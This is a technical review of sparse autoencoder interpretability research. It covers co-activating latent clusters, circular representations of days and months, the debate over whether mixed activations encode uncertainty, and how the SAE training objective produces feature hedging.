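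Latents that look like duplicates can differ. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, three latents from a cluster for ordinal words (2795, 6539 and 7341) all have "first" among their strongest examples. Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal from "zeroth" to "tenth", and found that latent 7341 was most active on "first", while the other two were about equally active on all the ordinals. "First" may have dominated the top examples partly because it is far more common in ordinary text than, say, "seventh".

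### A scale from "some of" to "all of"

Hubs like latent 8838 mark a feature that is either present or absent. A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B encodes something more like a quantity. Its latents fire on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of" and "most of". The hub, latent 12257, seems to represent "one of", latent 15441 "some of", latent 12649 "all of", and latent 5004 "one of" followed by a number, as in "one of five members".

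The hub fires on all of these phrases, including "all of", so its apparent label is too narrow. The phrases differ in which other latents fire with it:

| Phrase | Latents active besides the hub |
|---|---|
| "some of" | mainly 15441 |
| "many of" | 15441 and 12649, with 15441 stronger |
| "almost all of" | 15441 and 12649, with 12649 stronger |
| "all of" | mainly 12649 |
| "each of", "both of" | 5004 and 12649 |

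In the middle rows, as the phrase moves from "many of" towards "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. The same latents fire on both phrases, and only their relative strengths differ. Methods that record only whether each latent fired, as the co-activation scores do, would lose this information.

The labels in this cluster may be imprecise. Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases by matching patterns in the text, and their "each of" group also includes "neither of", which refers to none of the items. Gemma-2-2B reads from left to right, so when it processes "of" in "just one of five members", it hasn't reached "five" yet. Latent 5004, labelled "one of" plus a number, can therefore only be responding to earlier words, perhaps "just". The boundary between this latent's phrases and plain "one of" was the least clear, which Clarke and colleagues thought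 might be partly due to their hand labelling. The scale from "some" to "all" is more reliable because the quantity comes before "of".

Similar clusters appear in layer 18 and in a sparser SAE for layer 12, where the categories are more distinct. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one SAE.

### Position in a web address

The third composition case involves five latents in an SAE with 24,576 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They fire on the random-looking string at the end of a shortened social-media link, such as the "e2zNEIdX" in a Twitter address. GPT-2 breaks these strings into tokens of one or two characters. Clarke and colleagues measured each latent's average activation on single-character tokens at each position from 0 to 10. Four latents were active in different parts of the string. The fifth, latent 19054, fired mainly on lower-case letters, wherever they were.

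No single latent gives the exact position, but the latents' relative strengths might. For example, if two latents have overlapping ranges, equal activation would suggest a character near the middle of the overlap. Clarke and colleagues propose training one classifier to predict position from the five activations and another to predict it from the model's original activations, then comparing their accuracy, but they did not run this test. To count as composition, the cluster should distinguish more positions than it has latents.

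Even a good result would not show whether the composition comes from GPT-2 or from the SAE. An SAE with limited capacity might cover ten positions with four overlapping latents because it has no room for ten separate ones. Clarke and colleagues make this point, and say that the cluster may not reflect composition in GPT-2 at all. Likewise, the way the SAE describes "Friday" without a space in the weekday cluster may not be how the language model represents it.

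### Words with more than one reading

In the same SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, another five latents fire mainly on the word "how". Clarke and colleagues identified three uses of the word: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use…") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). One latent dominates for degree, one for questions, and two for manner. When the use is unclear, the activation is split among several latents, as in "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the word's meaning.

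Word order complicates this interpretation. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes "how" it hasn't seen "difficult", "doctors" or "I train you". The latents can depend only on "how" and what came before it, such as "realize", "guidelines on" or the start of a new sentence. One of the published examples for manner is "conclusions about how much wetland methane emissions…", which is about degree. The mistake makes sense if "about how" usually introduces manner, since GPT-2 has not yet read "much". So if the mixture represents uncertainty, it is probably uncertainty about what kind of phrase will follow, which could be high even where a person who sees the whole sentence finds no ambiguity.

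The second example is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on possessive endings. Clarke and colleagues describe three latents, one for things ("the valve's stem"), one for specific people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and one for people in general ("the sellers' promise"). For possessives between these categories, one latent's activation falls roughly linearly as another's rises, which they interpret as ambiguity about the kind of possessor.

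In the published examples, spelling distinguishes the two latents for people better than the proposed meanings do. The latent for "specific" people fires on the "s" after an apostrophe in all eight of its examples, including "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", which name nobody in particular. The latent for "generic" people fires on an apostrophe with no "s" after it in all eight of its examples, including "Jones'" and "Majors'", which are names. Sixteen top examples can't settle what the latents encode, but if spelling is the real difference, a mixture of the two doesn't indicate whether the possessor is a specific person.

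### Does mixed activation measure uncertainty?

Two latents can fire together without the model weighing two meanings. Suppose latent A fires by the amount that an activation's first coordinate exceeds 1, and latent B does the same with the second coordinate. A clear case of A lies at (5, 0) and a clear case of B at (0, 5). An activation at (3, 3) lies between these cases and makes both latents fire at strength 2, simply because each of its coordinates exceeds 1 by 2. Joint firing therefore doesn't by itself show which readings of an instruction a model had available or how strongly it favoured each, though that would be useful to know.

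The "of" cluster shows that this happens with unambiguous text. "Most of" activates both the "some of" latent and the "all of" latent, but it has its own distinct meaning, which lies between theirs. Composition and ambiguity can therefore produce the same pattern of activations, and telling them apart takes human judgement about the text. The graphs help partly, since clusters with a hub mostly seem to involve composition, while clusters in which nearly every latent is linked to every other mostly seem to involve ambiguity. The URL cluster is an exception, since it appears to be compositional but has no hub.

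Better evidence would link the mixture to the model's output. Levinson (2026) tested for this link in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, using an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The study grouped latents by their decoder directions rather than by co-occurrence. For each of 13 promising groups, Levinson fitted a shape such as a triangle, whose corners are the extreme cases and whose interior points are mixtures. Each token then has mixture weights that add up to one. If the model represents several possibilities at once, these weights should predict its next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. If the latents merely cover different regions, the best single latent should do about as well.

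Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three control groups of randomly chosen latents did. The margins were moderate. In the group with the most consistent result, the mixture weights explained 61% of the variance near the corners, compared with 54% for the best single latent. In the interior, the figures were about 24% and 16%.

Passing does not show that the weights are probabilities, because weights drawn from every latent in the group, up to 26, are compared with just one latent. A group that carried several unrelated distinctions could also beat a single latent, and Levinson raises this possibility for the most consistent group. Only one of the five passing groups also responded to steering. It appears to separate first, second and third person, and pushing the model towards one of its corners produced matching text 42% of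 the time, compared with 36% for one of the random groups. The grammatical-person group's mixture weights helped only near the corners. In the interior, where mixtures should matter most, the best single latent predicted better.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, offer stronger evidence that two readings can be active at once. They used sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill…". "The bill" may be the object of "signed", and then a comma could follow, or it may be the subject of a new clause, and then "was" could follow. They searched the SAEs of Pythia-70M for latents that affected the model's preference between the two continuations, and found some that detect objects, subjects and the ends of clauses. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the latents for each reading were active.

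Hanna and Mueller then set the object latents at "the bill" to zero and the subject latents to a high value, and moved the end-of-clause signal back to the verb. This reversed the model's usual preference for the first reading. Changing the same number of random latents did not. So both sets of latents are active in ambiguous sentences, and they push the model's predictions in opposite directions. The latents that Hanna and Mueller annotated are only part of the mechanism, since keeping them and removing everything else did not accurately reproduce the model's behaviour.

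Hanna and Mueller also distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. Gemma-2-2B can often answer a question that depends on the correct reading, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled." But the latents that influenced its answers hardly overlapped with those that had encoded the two readings, and changing the earlier latents made little difference to the answers. They found no mechanism that compared the two readings or flagged the conflict between them.

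The uncertainty reading is therefore plausible in some cases, but it is unproven for the clusters that inspired it. Clarke and colleagues did not change any latents in the "how" cluster or check whether their relative activations match the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to different continuations. Until someone runs these tests, a mixture of "how" latents is better evidence about the position of an activation than about the model's confidence.

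### When separate labels are enough

Clarke and colleagues describe individual latents as "largely independently interpretable", even inside clusters. Each of the seven day latents fires only on its own day. In the "of" cluster, a person who knew only the labels "some of" and "all of" could probably guess that the two latents firing together mean "most of". If labels combine this predictably, co-activation adds detail to them without making them wrong. Latent 8838 is different because nobody would guess "no leading space" from the label "Tuesday".

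It is unclear how common each situation is. Clarke and colleagues had already seen the texts when they judged the combinations predictable. A stricter test would be to give people the separate labels and ask them to predict which phrases activate each combination.

A cluster can also form without this sort of composition. One cluster in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the words "two" to "ten" but not on the digits. The activation strengths of two of its latents, 8129 and 6449, track the size of the number, rather than each word having its own latent or combination of latents. Clarke and colleagues found no other cluster in that layer that separated the words more cleanly. They could not explain why position in a URL seems to involve a combination of latents while number words rely on activation strength.

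The same cluster doesn't respond to "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the model's activations, to detect the number words from "one" to "ten". The probe found such a direction, and latent 9869 matched it best. This latent fires most strongly on "one" but rarely fires together with the other number latents. The clustering method had therefore correctly counted how often the latents fire together, but it missed that latent 9869 is related to the others in meaning and direction because that latent fires independently.

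Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (2024). A more mundane possibility is that the shared latents fire more strongly for larger numbers, so "one" produces the weakest activation, which may fall below their JumpReLU thresholds. Measuring how far below the threshold "one" falls would help distinguish these explanations. Under either, latent 9869 would look isolated in a co-activation graph, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it shares a property with "two" and "three".

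### How far the case studies reach

Clarke and colleagues found their Gemma-2-2B examples by looking through clusters of about five to seven latents in four layers and picking out ones they could interpret. They call their list non-exhaustive and do not report what share of clusters made sense, so the examples show that composition occurs but not how often. They report that the Gemma clusters were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small, and that the most active latents on the relevant texts were less likely to belong to the cluster.

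The plots can also make the relationship between latents look more orderly than it is. If most texts activate only one or two latents in a small cluster, a plot of the activations will have corners where one latent fires and edges where two do, whatever the latents represent. Interpretable corners may show only that each latent is interpretable on its own. Evidence for composition has to come from texts along the edges, as it does for "many of" and "almost all of".

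The study's main gap is that it never changes a latent to see what happens. Deng and colleagues did this with groups of co-active latents in Gemma-2-2B. On prompts about countries, they switched off the group for one country and amplified the group for another, so that the model answered a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. This worked 96% of the time with whole groups and 83% of the time with only the most influential latent from each. When they replaced both the country and the type of fact, the success rates were 90% and 75%. Whole groups may have done better because they span many layers and can change the model's activations more than one latent can, rather than because of composition. The method worked much less well on verbs, where replacing both the verb and the transformation succeeded 19% of the time.

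Deng and colleagues also found misleading labels. None of the groups they extracted from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland. A language model had written each description from that latent's activating texts alone. The same method would have labeled latent 8838 "Tuesday".

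The same kind of composition as in the weekday cluster also appears in a larger model. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 Small, and examined how latents respond to years. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A latent that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 cannot identify a year on its own, and neither can a latent for the 1980s, but together they can pick out 1987.

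Groups of units that work together also occur outside SAEs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions and tests the resulting groups by intervening on them in new prompts. One group contains six neurons, each in a different layer, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The study reports thousands of groups with similar properties. Because these groups consist of the model's own neurons, they can't be a side effect of an SAE's limited capacity, as the URL cluster might still be.

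## Features that need more than one direction

The five latents that track position in a web address may work together only because the SAE had no room for more latents. To show that a dependence exists in the language model itself, researchers need evidence from the model's activations. The best-studied evidence concerns days of the week and months of the year, which several models arrange in a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so a single SAE latent, which has only one decoder direction, cannot represent it.

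### When a feature can't be split

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to be a list of several numbers instead of a single strength. Any two ordinary features could be listed together like this, so they needed a way to pick out the lists that really belong together. They call a feature reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two parts that meet at least one of these conditions:

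- The parts are independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, which means that in some cases one part is switched off, and these cases don't overlap with the rest. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction, because a token names only one breed.

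A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either of these ways. Both conditions concern only the text on which the feature is active.

Suppose a feature takes the values (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. Rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The distribution also isn't a mixture with one part on a straight line, because a line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have probability zero.

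Real activations are noisy and rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues compute two scores for two-dimensional slices of the data. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line, whose width depends on how far the points typically lie from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low ε-mixture index.

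These scores don't distinguish well between a continuous ring and a few points arranged in a ring. If the seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a heptagon, a line through two of them would contain 2/7 of the data, or 29%. The best band on a continuous circle contains about 22% at the setting Engels and colleagues used (ε = 0.1). Under the strict definition, the seven points would even count as a mixture. So a good score is evidence that the days lie in a shared plane, but not that the positions between them mean anything.

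### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. They reasoned that an SAE with only two latents for a two-dimensional feature would usually need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE would more likely learn many latents whose decoder directions lie close together in the same plane. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the reconstructions.

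In GPT-2 Small, one group of latents arranged the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two scores. The ranking depends somewhat on how the scores are combined, since the months ranked 105th when they were combined another way. Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

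The days of the week might form a circle in a model's activations without that circle affecting the output. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The experiment located the circle in the activation at the word "Monday", replaced Monday's position on it with another day's, and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Most of the information the models needed about the starting day was therefore in the circle's two dimensions.

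The plane from the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using it moved the average difference between the scores of the original answer and the intended new answer to −2.01, where a negative value favours the new answer. A plane fitted directly to the activations reached −2.58. Applied at layer 6, however, the SAE's plane reached −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. In this case, a group of latents picked out something that the model uses and that no single latent in the group represents.

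Researchers have since looked for more complicated shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models represent the positions of stars on a sphere, and describes this sphere as irreducible in the same sense.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

The intervention shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they compute the answer by moving around it. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

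In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt. They could not find a circle for the answer there, and the circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

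The paper's best evidence comes from moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. When the part that encodes the answer to a month question was put into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting cases where it added an extra 100, such as 114 instead of 14). It never responded with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers in this test, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position in the year.

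This result is consistent with the earlier intervention, which changed the starting day before the addition took place. The model still uses multi-dimensional features to add, but not the ones that a plot of the months would suggest. Feucht and colleagues found that it represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and that just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of that layer's computation for the addition. The study covers one model and only questions that involve adding forwards.

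It is also disputed whether positions between the days on the circle represent times. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

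Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had found smooth changes when steering around the ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute that smoothness to steering at a late layer, where changes in the activation pass almost directly into the output.

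Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the space between two days represents uncertainty about which one is meant. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not sideways towards the other day. In an SAE, this would probably look like one day's latent firing more weakly instead of two days' latents firing together. Days are an unusual case, though, because there are only seven. Colours and temperatures vary continuously and might behave differently, but the researchers did not test them. They don't regard the circle itself as spurious.

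### How latents with one direction cover a curve

An SAE usually represents a continuous curve with many latents, each of which responds to one stretch of it. Suppose eight latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, 45 degrees apart, and each fires when the activation is within 30 degrees of its own direction. Each latent covers 60 degrees and overlaps each neighbour by 15 degrees. Of the 28 possible pairs, the 8 neighbouring pairs sometimes fire together and the other 20 never do, although all eight latents together encode a single feature.

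If the feature is active on 1% of tokens and every angle is equally likely, two neighbours fire together 150 times as often as they would by chance. The 20 pairs that aren't neighbours never fire together. A co-occurrence graph would link each latent to its neighbours, but the top-activating texts for a single latent would make its part of the circle look like a separate concept.

The number of latents needed depends on how accurate the reconstruction must be. If only one latent may be active at a time, the error is the distance from the activation to the nearest latent's line. On a circle of radius 1, keeping this error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. If two may be active together, four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point exactly. (Two would be enough if latents could take negative values.)

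Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general lower bound. Let d be the number of dimensions of the feature, t its strength, ε the largest error allowed, and k the number of decoder directions that may combine to reconstruct it on one token. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

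where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. With k = 1, halving the error roughly doubles the bound for a two-dimensional feature, quadruples it for a three-dimensional one, and multiplies it by eight for a four-dimensional one. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough and the feature need not be split.

The bound assumes that the feature takes every direction within some region, and seven isolated points don't fill a region. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents could cover the days of the week no matter how small the allowed error, and the seven single-day latents in GPT-2 Small's weekday cluster would be a reasonable way to do it.

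An SAE with an L0 of 50 could easily use two or three active latents for one feature, so the bound alone doesn't explain why SAEs split features. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the L1 penalty causes the splitting. Suppose an activation of length 1 points diagonally between two perpendicular latents. To reconstruct it, each latent must be active at about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing along the diagonal could reconstruct it with an activation of 1, which lowers the penalty. Adding latents at other angles lowers the penalty in the same way, so the L1 penalty favours adding more until the gaps between them are small. They proved that under an L1 penalty the compact set of perpendicular directions is not the best solution.

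That proof treats one feature in isolation and assumes the SAE finds the best possible code for each input. It also doesn't cover designs such as TopK, which have no L1 penalty. But in a synthetic test with a circle, a sphere and a helix, all five standard designs tested, including TopK, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. Grouped latents, which let one unit have several directions, avoided this.

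The results for language models are less tidy. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a curved set of activations, or manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their relative strengths indicate the position on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region, and the latents rarely fire together. In *dilution*, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

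They first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data that combined known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active at a time. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer latents were active and diluted them when many more were.

None of the five sparse autoencoder designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B achieved compact capture. Each manifold was reconstructed by adding latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which points to dilution. Individual latents fired over limited, overlapping ranges of the manifold.

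The SAE's design also affected the boundaries between latents' regions. Around the days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty produced straighter boundaries. So although the relationship between the days comes from the language model, the boundaries that give each latent its apparent meaning come partly from the SAE. Two SAEs could reconstruct the same curve equally well and still lead a reader to label their latents differently.

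### Why related features overlap

Why would a language model arrange months in a circle? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shape to how often words appear near each other in text. For months i and j, they consider the ratio

P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))

which is the observed/expected ratio again, this time for words in the same stretch of text. In Wikipedia, this ratio depends mostly on how far apart the months are. January and February are related in about the same way as June and July.

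Simple word-embedding models learn from these ratios alone. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the ratio depends only on the distance around a cycle, the main directions in which the embeddings vary are sines and cosines of the position in the cycle. The strongest pair gives month j the coordinates (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)), up to scale, so the months lie on a circle. Weaker pairs with shorter periods add ripples. The prediction matched both word embeddings and the internal activations of large language models.

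The circle of months largely survived after every sentence that mentioned two months was removed. Many other words vary with the time of year, and their links to the months are enough to recover the order. So the dependence doesn't come from just a few pairs that happen to occur together. Latents for two months, like those for Monday and Tuesday, can be mutually exclusive and still have related directions, because the words appear in similar passages.

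In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such correlations affect superposition. They turned Wikipedia passages into bags of words, which are lists of which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. They then trained a small network to compress each list into far fewer numbers and recover it. This network stands in for the language model, not for the SAE, and its features are known because they are the words.

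Let wᵢ be the direction the network gives to word i, and let fᵢ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The network's estimate for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words and bᵢ is a constant offset. The sum is the interference. In the older account of superposition, the network keeps these overlaps small and uses a negative offset to remove what remains.

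Interference can also help. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, an overlap of 0.4 with "December" and an offset of −0.4. If a passage contains only "Christmas", the estimate for "Christmas" is 0.2. If "December" is also present, the estimate rises to 0.6, which is closer to the correct value of 1. If only "December" is present, the overlap and the offset cancel, so the estimate is correctly 0.

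Prieto and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better on real passages, where related words provided evidence. The context improved the estimate in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". The months formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the network could use only 200 numbers. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers and returned when training penalised large weights.

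They explain this by the size of the weights. Storing each word separately and filtering out the interference requires weights with a total squared length of about 1 per word, while following the main patterns of correlation requires only about 1 per number in the compressed code. A network with little room or a penalty on large weights therefore does better when related words share directions.

The newer account differs from the older one in degree. Elhage and colleagues had already reported that correlated features end up side by side when there's no room to make them perpendicular, and that with even less room the network stores only their sum. But their correlated features came in small artificial sets, which could not produce the broad patterns found in text. Filtering also remains important in the newer experiments. In one network with 800 numbers, a linear decoder could recover 522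 words, most of them very frequent, while 4,073 needed the nonlinear step.

If language models behave similarly, an SAE latent for "Christmas" that responds weakly to "December" may reflect the model's own geometry rather than an error that training should remove. But the bag-of-words network is much simpler than a language model and only reconstructs its input, so it is unclear how much language models use this overlap.

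### One circle or two linear features?

A circle can also be described as two ordinary linear features, with cos θ stored along one direction and sin θ along another. Plotting the two values against each other draws the circle. Prieto and colleagues call these *value-coding* features because each holds a number, such as a coordinate, rather than marking whether something is present.

Such shapes can appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned each city's coordinates, and a plot of two linear probes recovered the map. Keeping only those two directions in the embeddings lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, gave similar results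 with sines and cosines. In these networks, the shape reflects what the task requires, and correlations between words can't explain it.

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies within a plane, but they object to the assumption that every feature has just one dimension. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a feature, but whichever definition is used, the two coordinates can't be interpreted separately. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, and only the sine distinguishes them. An SAE trained for sparsity may not learn the sine and cosine directions at all, because latents that each cover part of the circle can encode it more sparsely.

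## How training builds correlations into latents

The circular arrangement of months and the overlap between word directions come from the language model. SAE training adds its own distortions, because when features occur together, training can lower the loss without representing each feature separately. One can work out most of these distortions by hand in synthetic data, where the features are known.

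### The independence assumption in the objective

The training objective has no term for pairs of latents, which in Bayesian terms amounts to assuming that the latents are independent under the prior. Suppose an activation x is Dz plus Gaussian noise, and each code z has prior probability proportional to exp(−λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)). By Bayes' rule, the most probable code given x is the one that maximises this prior times the probability of x given z. The negative logarithm of that product is, up to scaling and a constant, the squared error plus the L1 penalty. Sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, searches for the code that minimises this sum for each activation separately.

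The prior factors into exp(−λz₁) × exp(−λz₂) × …, with one factor per latent, so it treats the latents as independent. Two latents at strength 1 therefore add 2λ to the loss whether they stand for "Byzantine Empire" and "medieval history" or for "Byzantine Empire" and "Arabic text". A prior that allowed for dependence would penalize "medieval history" less when "Byzantine Empire" is active, because "Byzantine Empire" makes it likely.

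Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) set out this Bayesian reading in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, but their experiments are on images, and they use it to criticise a different kind of independence, between image patches. The penalty also adds up over patches, so the prior treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. SAEs that they trained to link neighbouring patches recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The prior can therefore affect what an SAE learns, at least for patches.

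The argument about patches adapts an earlier one about tokens by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *Priors in Time*. They found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a language model's activations, so activations at successive tokens are far from independent. The activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text, whereas the prior implies the same sparsity at every position.

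Only the L1 penalty corresponds exactly to a prior in which latents on the same token are independent. TopK instead fixes how many latents can fire on each token, so latents compete for those places. SAEs can still learn latents that fire together when the data favour it, because the prior doesn't rule out dependence. But when two latents usually fire together, the full penalty applies to both each time, so training can often lower the loss by merging them.

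Lubana and colleagues go further and say that the linear representation hypothesis itself implies that features vary independently, but writing activations as a weighted sum of features does not require this.

Theory offers some guidance on which dependences are harmful. Classical proofs that shallow SAEs recover the true directions typically assume independent codes, as Costa and Tolooshams note. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that features are stable under dictionary learning if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Correlated features such as "December" and "Christmas" can meet this condition, because each can occur without the other even if "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Nested features can't, because switching off "medieval history" forces "Byzantine Empire" to zero.

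The extreme case is two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths were also always equal, only their sum would appear in the data.

### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents, starting with the smallest case, one latent and two features. The features f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. On 30% of tokens only f₁ is present, on 10% both are, and on the rest neither is. The latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Ideally it would represent f₁ and ignore f₂, giving no error on tokens with f₁ alone and a squared error of 1 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.1 over all tokens.

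Now tilt the latent's direction by an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, so that d = (cos θ, sin θ). Reconstructing x along d leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)². This equals sin²θ when only f₁ is present and 1 − sin 2θ when both are, so the average is

error(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small angle θ (in radians), the first term rises by about 0.3θ² while the second falls by about 0.2θ, so a slight tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2/3, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where it is about 0.070, down from 0.100 with no tilt. The best direction is roughly (0.96, 0.29). The latent then reconstructs f₁ slightly wrongly whenever f₁ occurs alone, but recovers part of f₂ when both occur.

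This effect is called feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for this example and found that an L1 penalty did not shift the minimum. They also swapped the proportions, so that f₁ occurred alone on 10% of tokens and with f₂ on 30%. By the same calculation, the best tilt is then about 40 degrees, almost halfway between the features, and the error falls from 0.30 to about 0.05. The two features are correlated in both versions, but no co-activation score could reveal the correlation because there is only one latent.

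They then trained single-latent SAEs, with a separate encoder and a decoder bias, on features that were related in different ways. Here f₁ was present on 25% of tokens.

| Relation | f₂ present when f₁ is | f₂ present when f₁ is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ only |
| Nested (f₂ needs f₁) | 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, if the L1 penalty is low |
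| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | f₁ *minus* some f₂ |

A short calculation explains the signs. If the latent simply switches on with f₁, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is

f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)] f₂

The bracket is the difference between the two percentages in the table. It is zero for independent features, positive for the nested and positively correlated ones, and negative for the last pair. In the nested case, the trained latent's f₂ component was about a quarter of its f₁ component in both the encoder and the decoder. The tilt calculation gives a ratio of 0.24 for these rates.

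Independent features also appear in the SAE, but in the decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The bias contained f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of tokens on which f₂ occurs. Because the SAE had no latent for f₂, the best constant estimate of the feature was its average.

A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only in the positively correlated case. There, a latent tilted towards f₂ also fires on tokens that contain f₂ alone, and a high enough penalty on these extra activations prevents the tilt. When the features are nested, f₂ never appears alone, and when they are negatively correlated, the latent's negative f₂ component doesn't make it fire more often, so neither case has extra activations to penalize.

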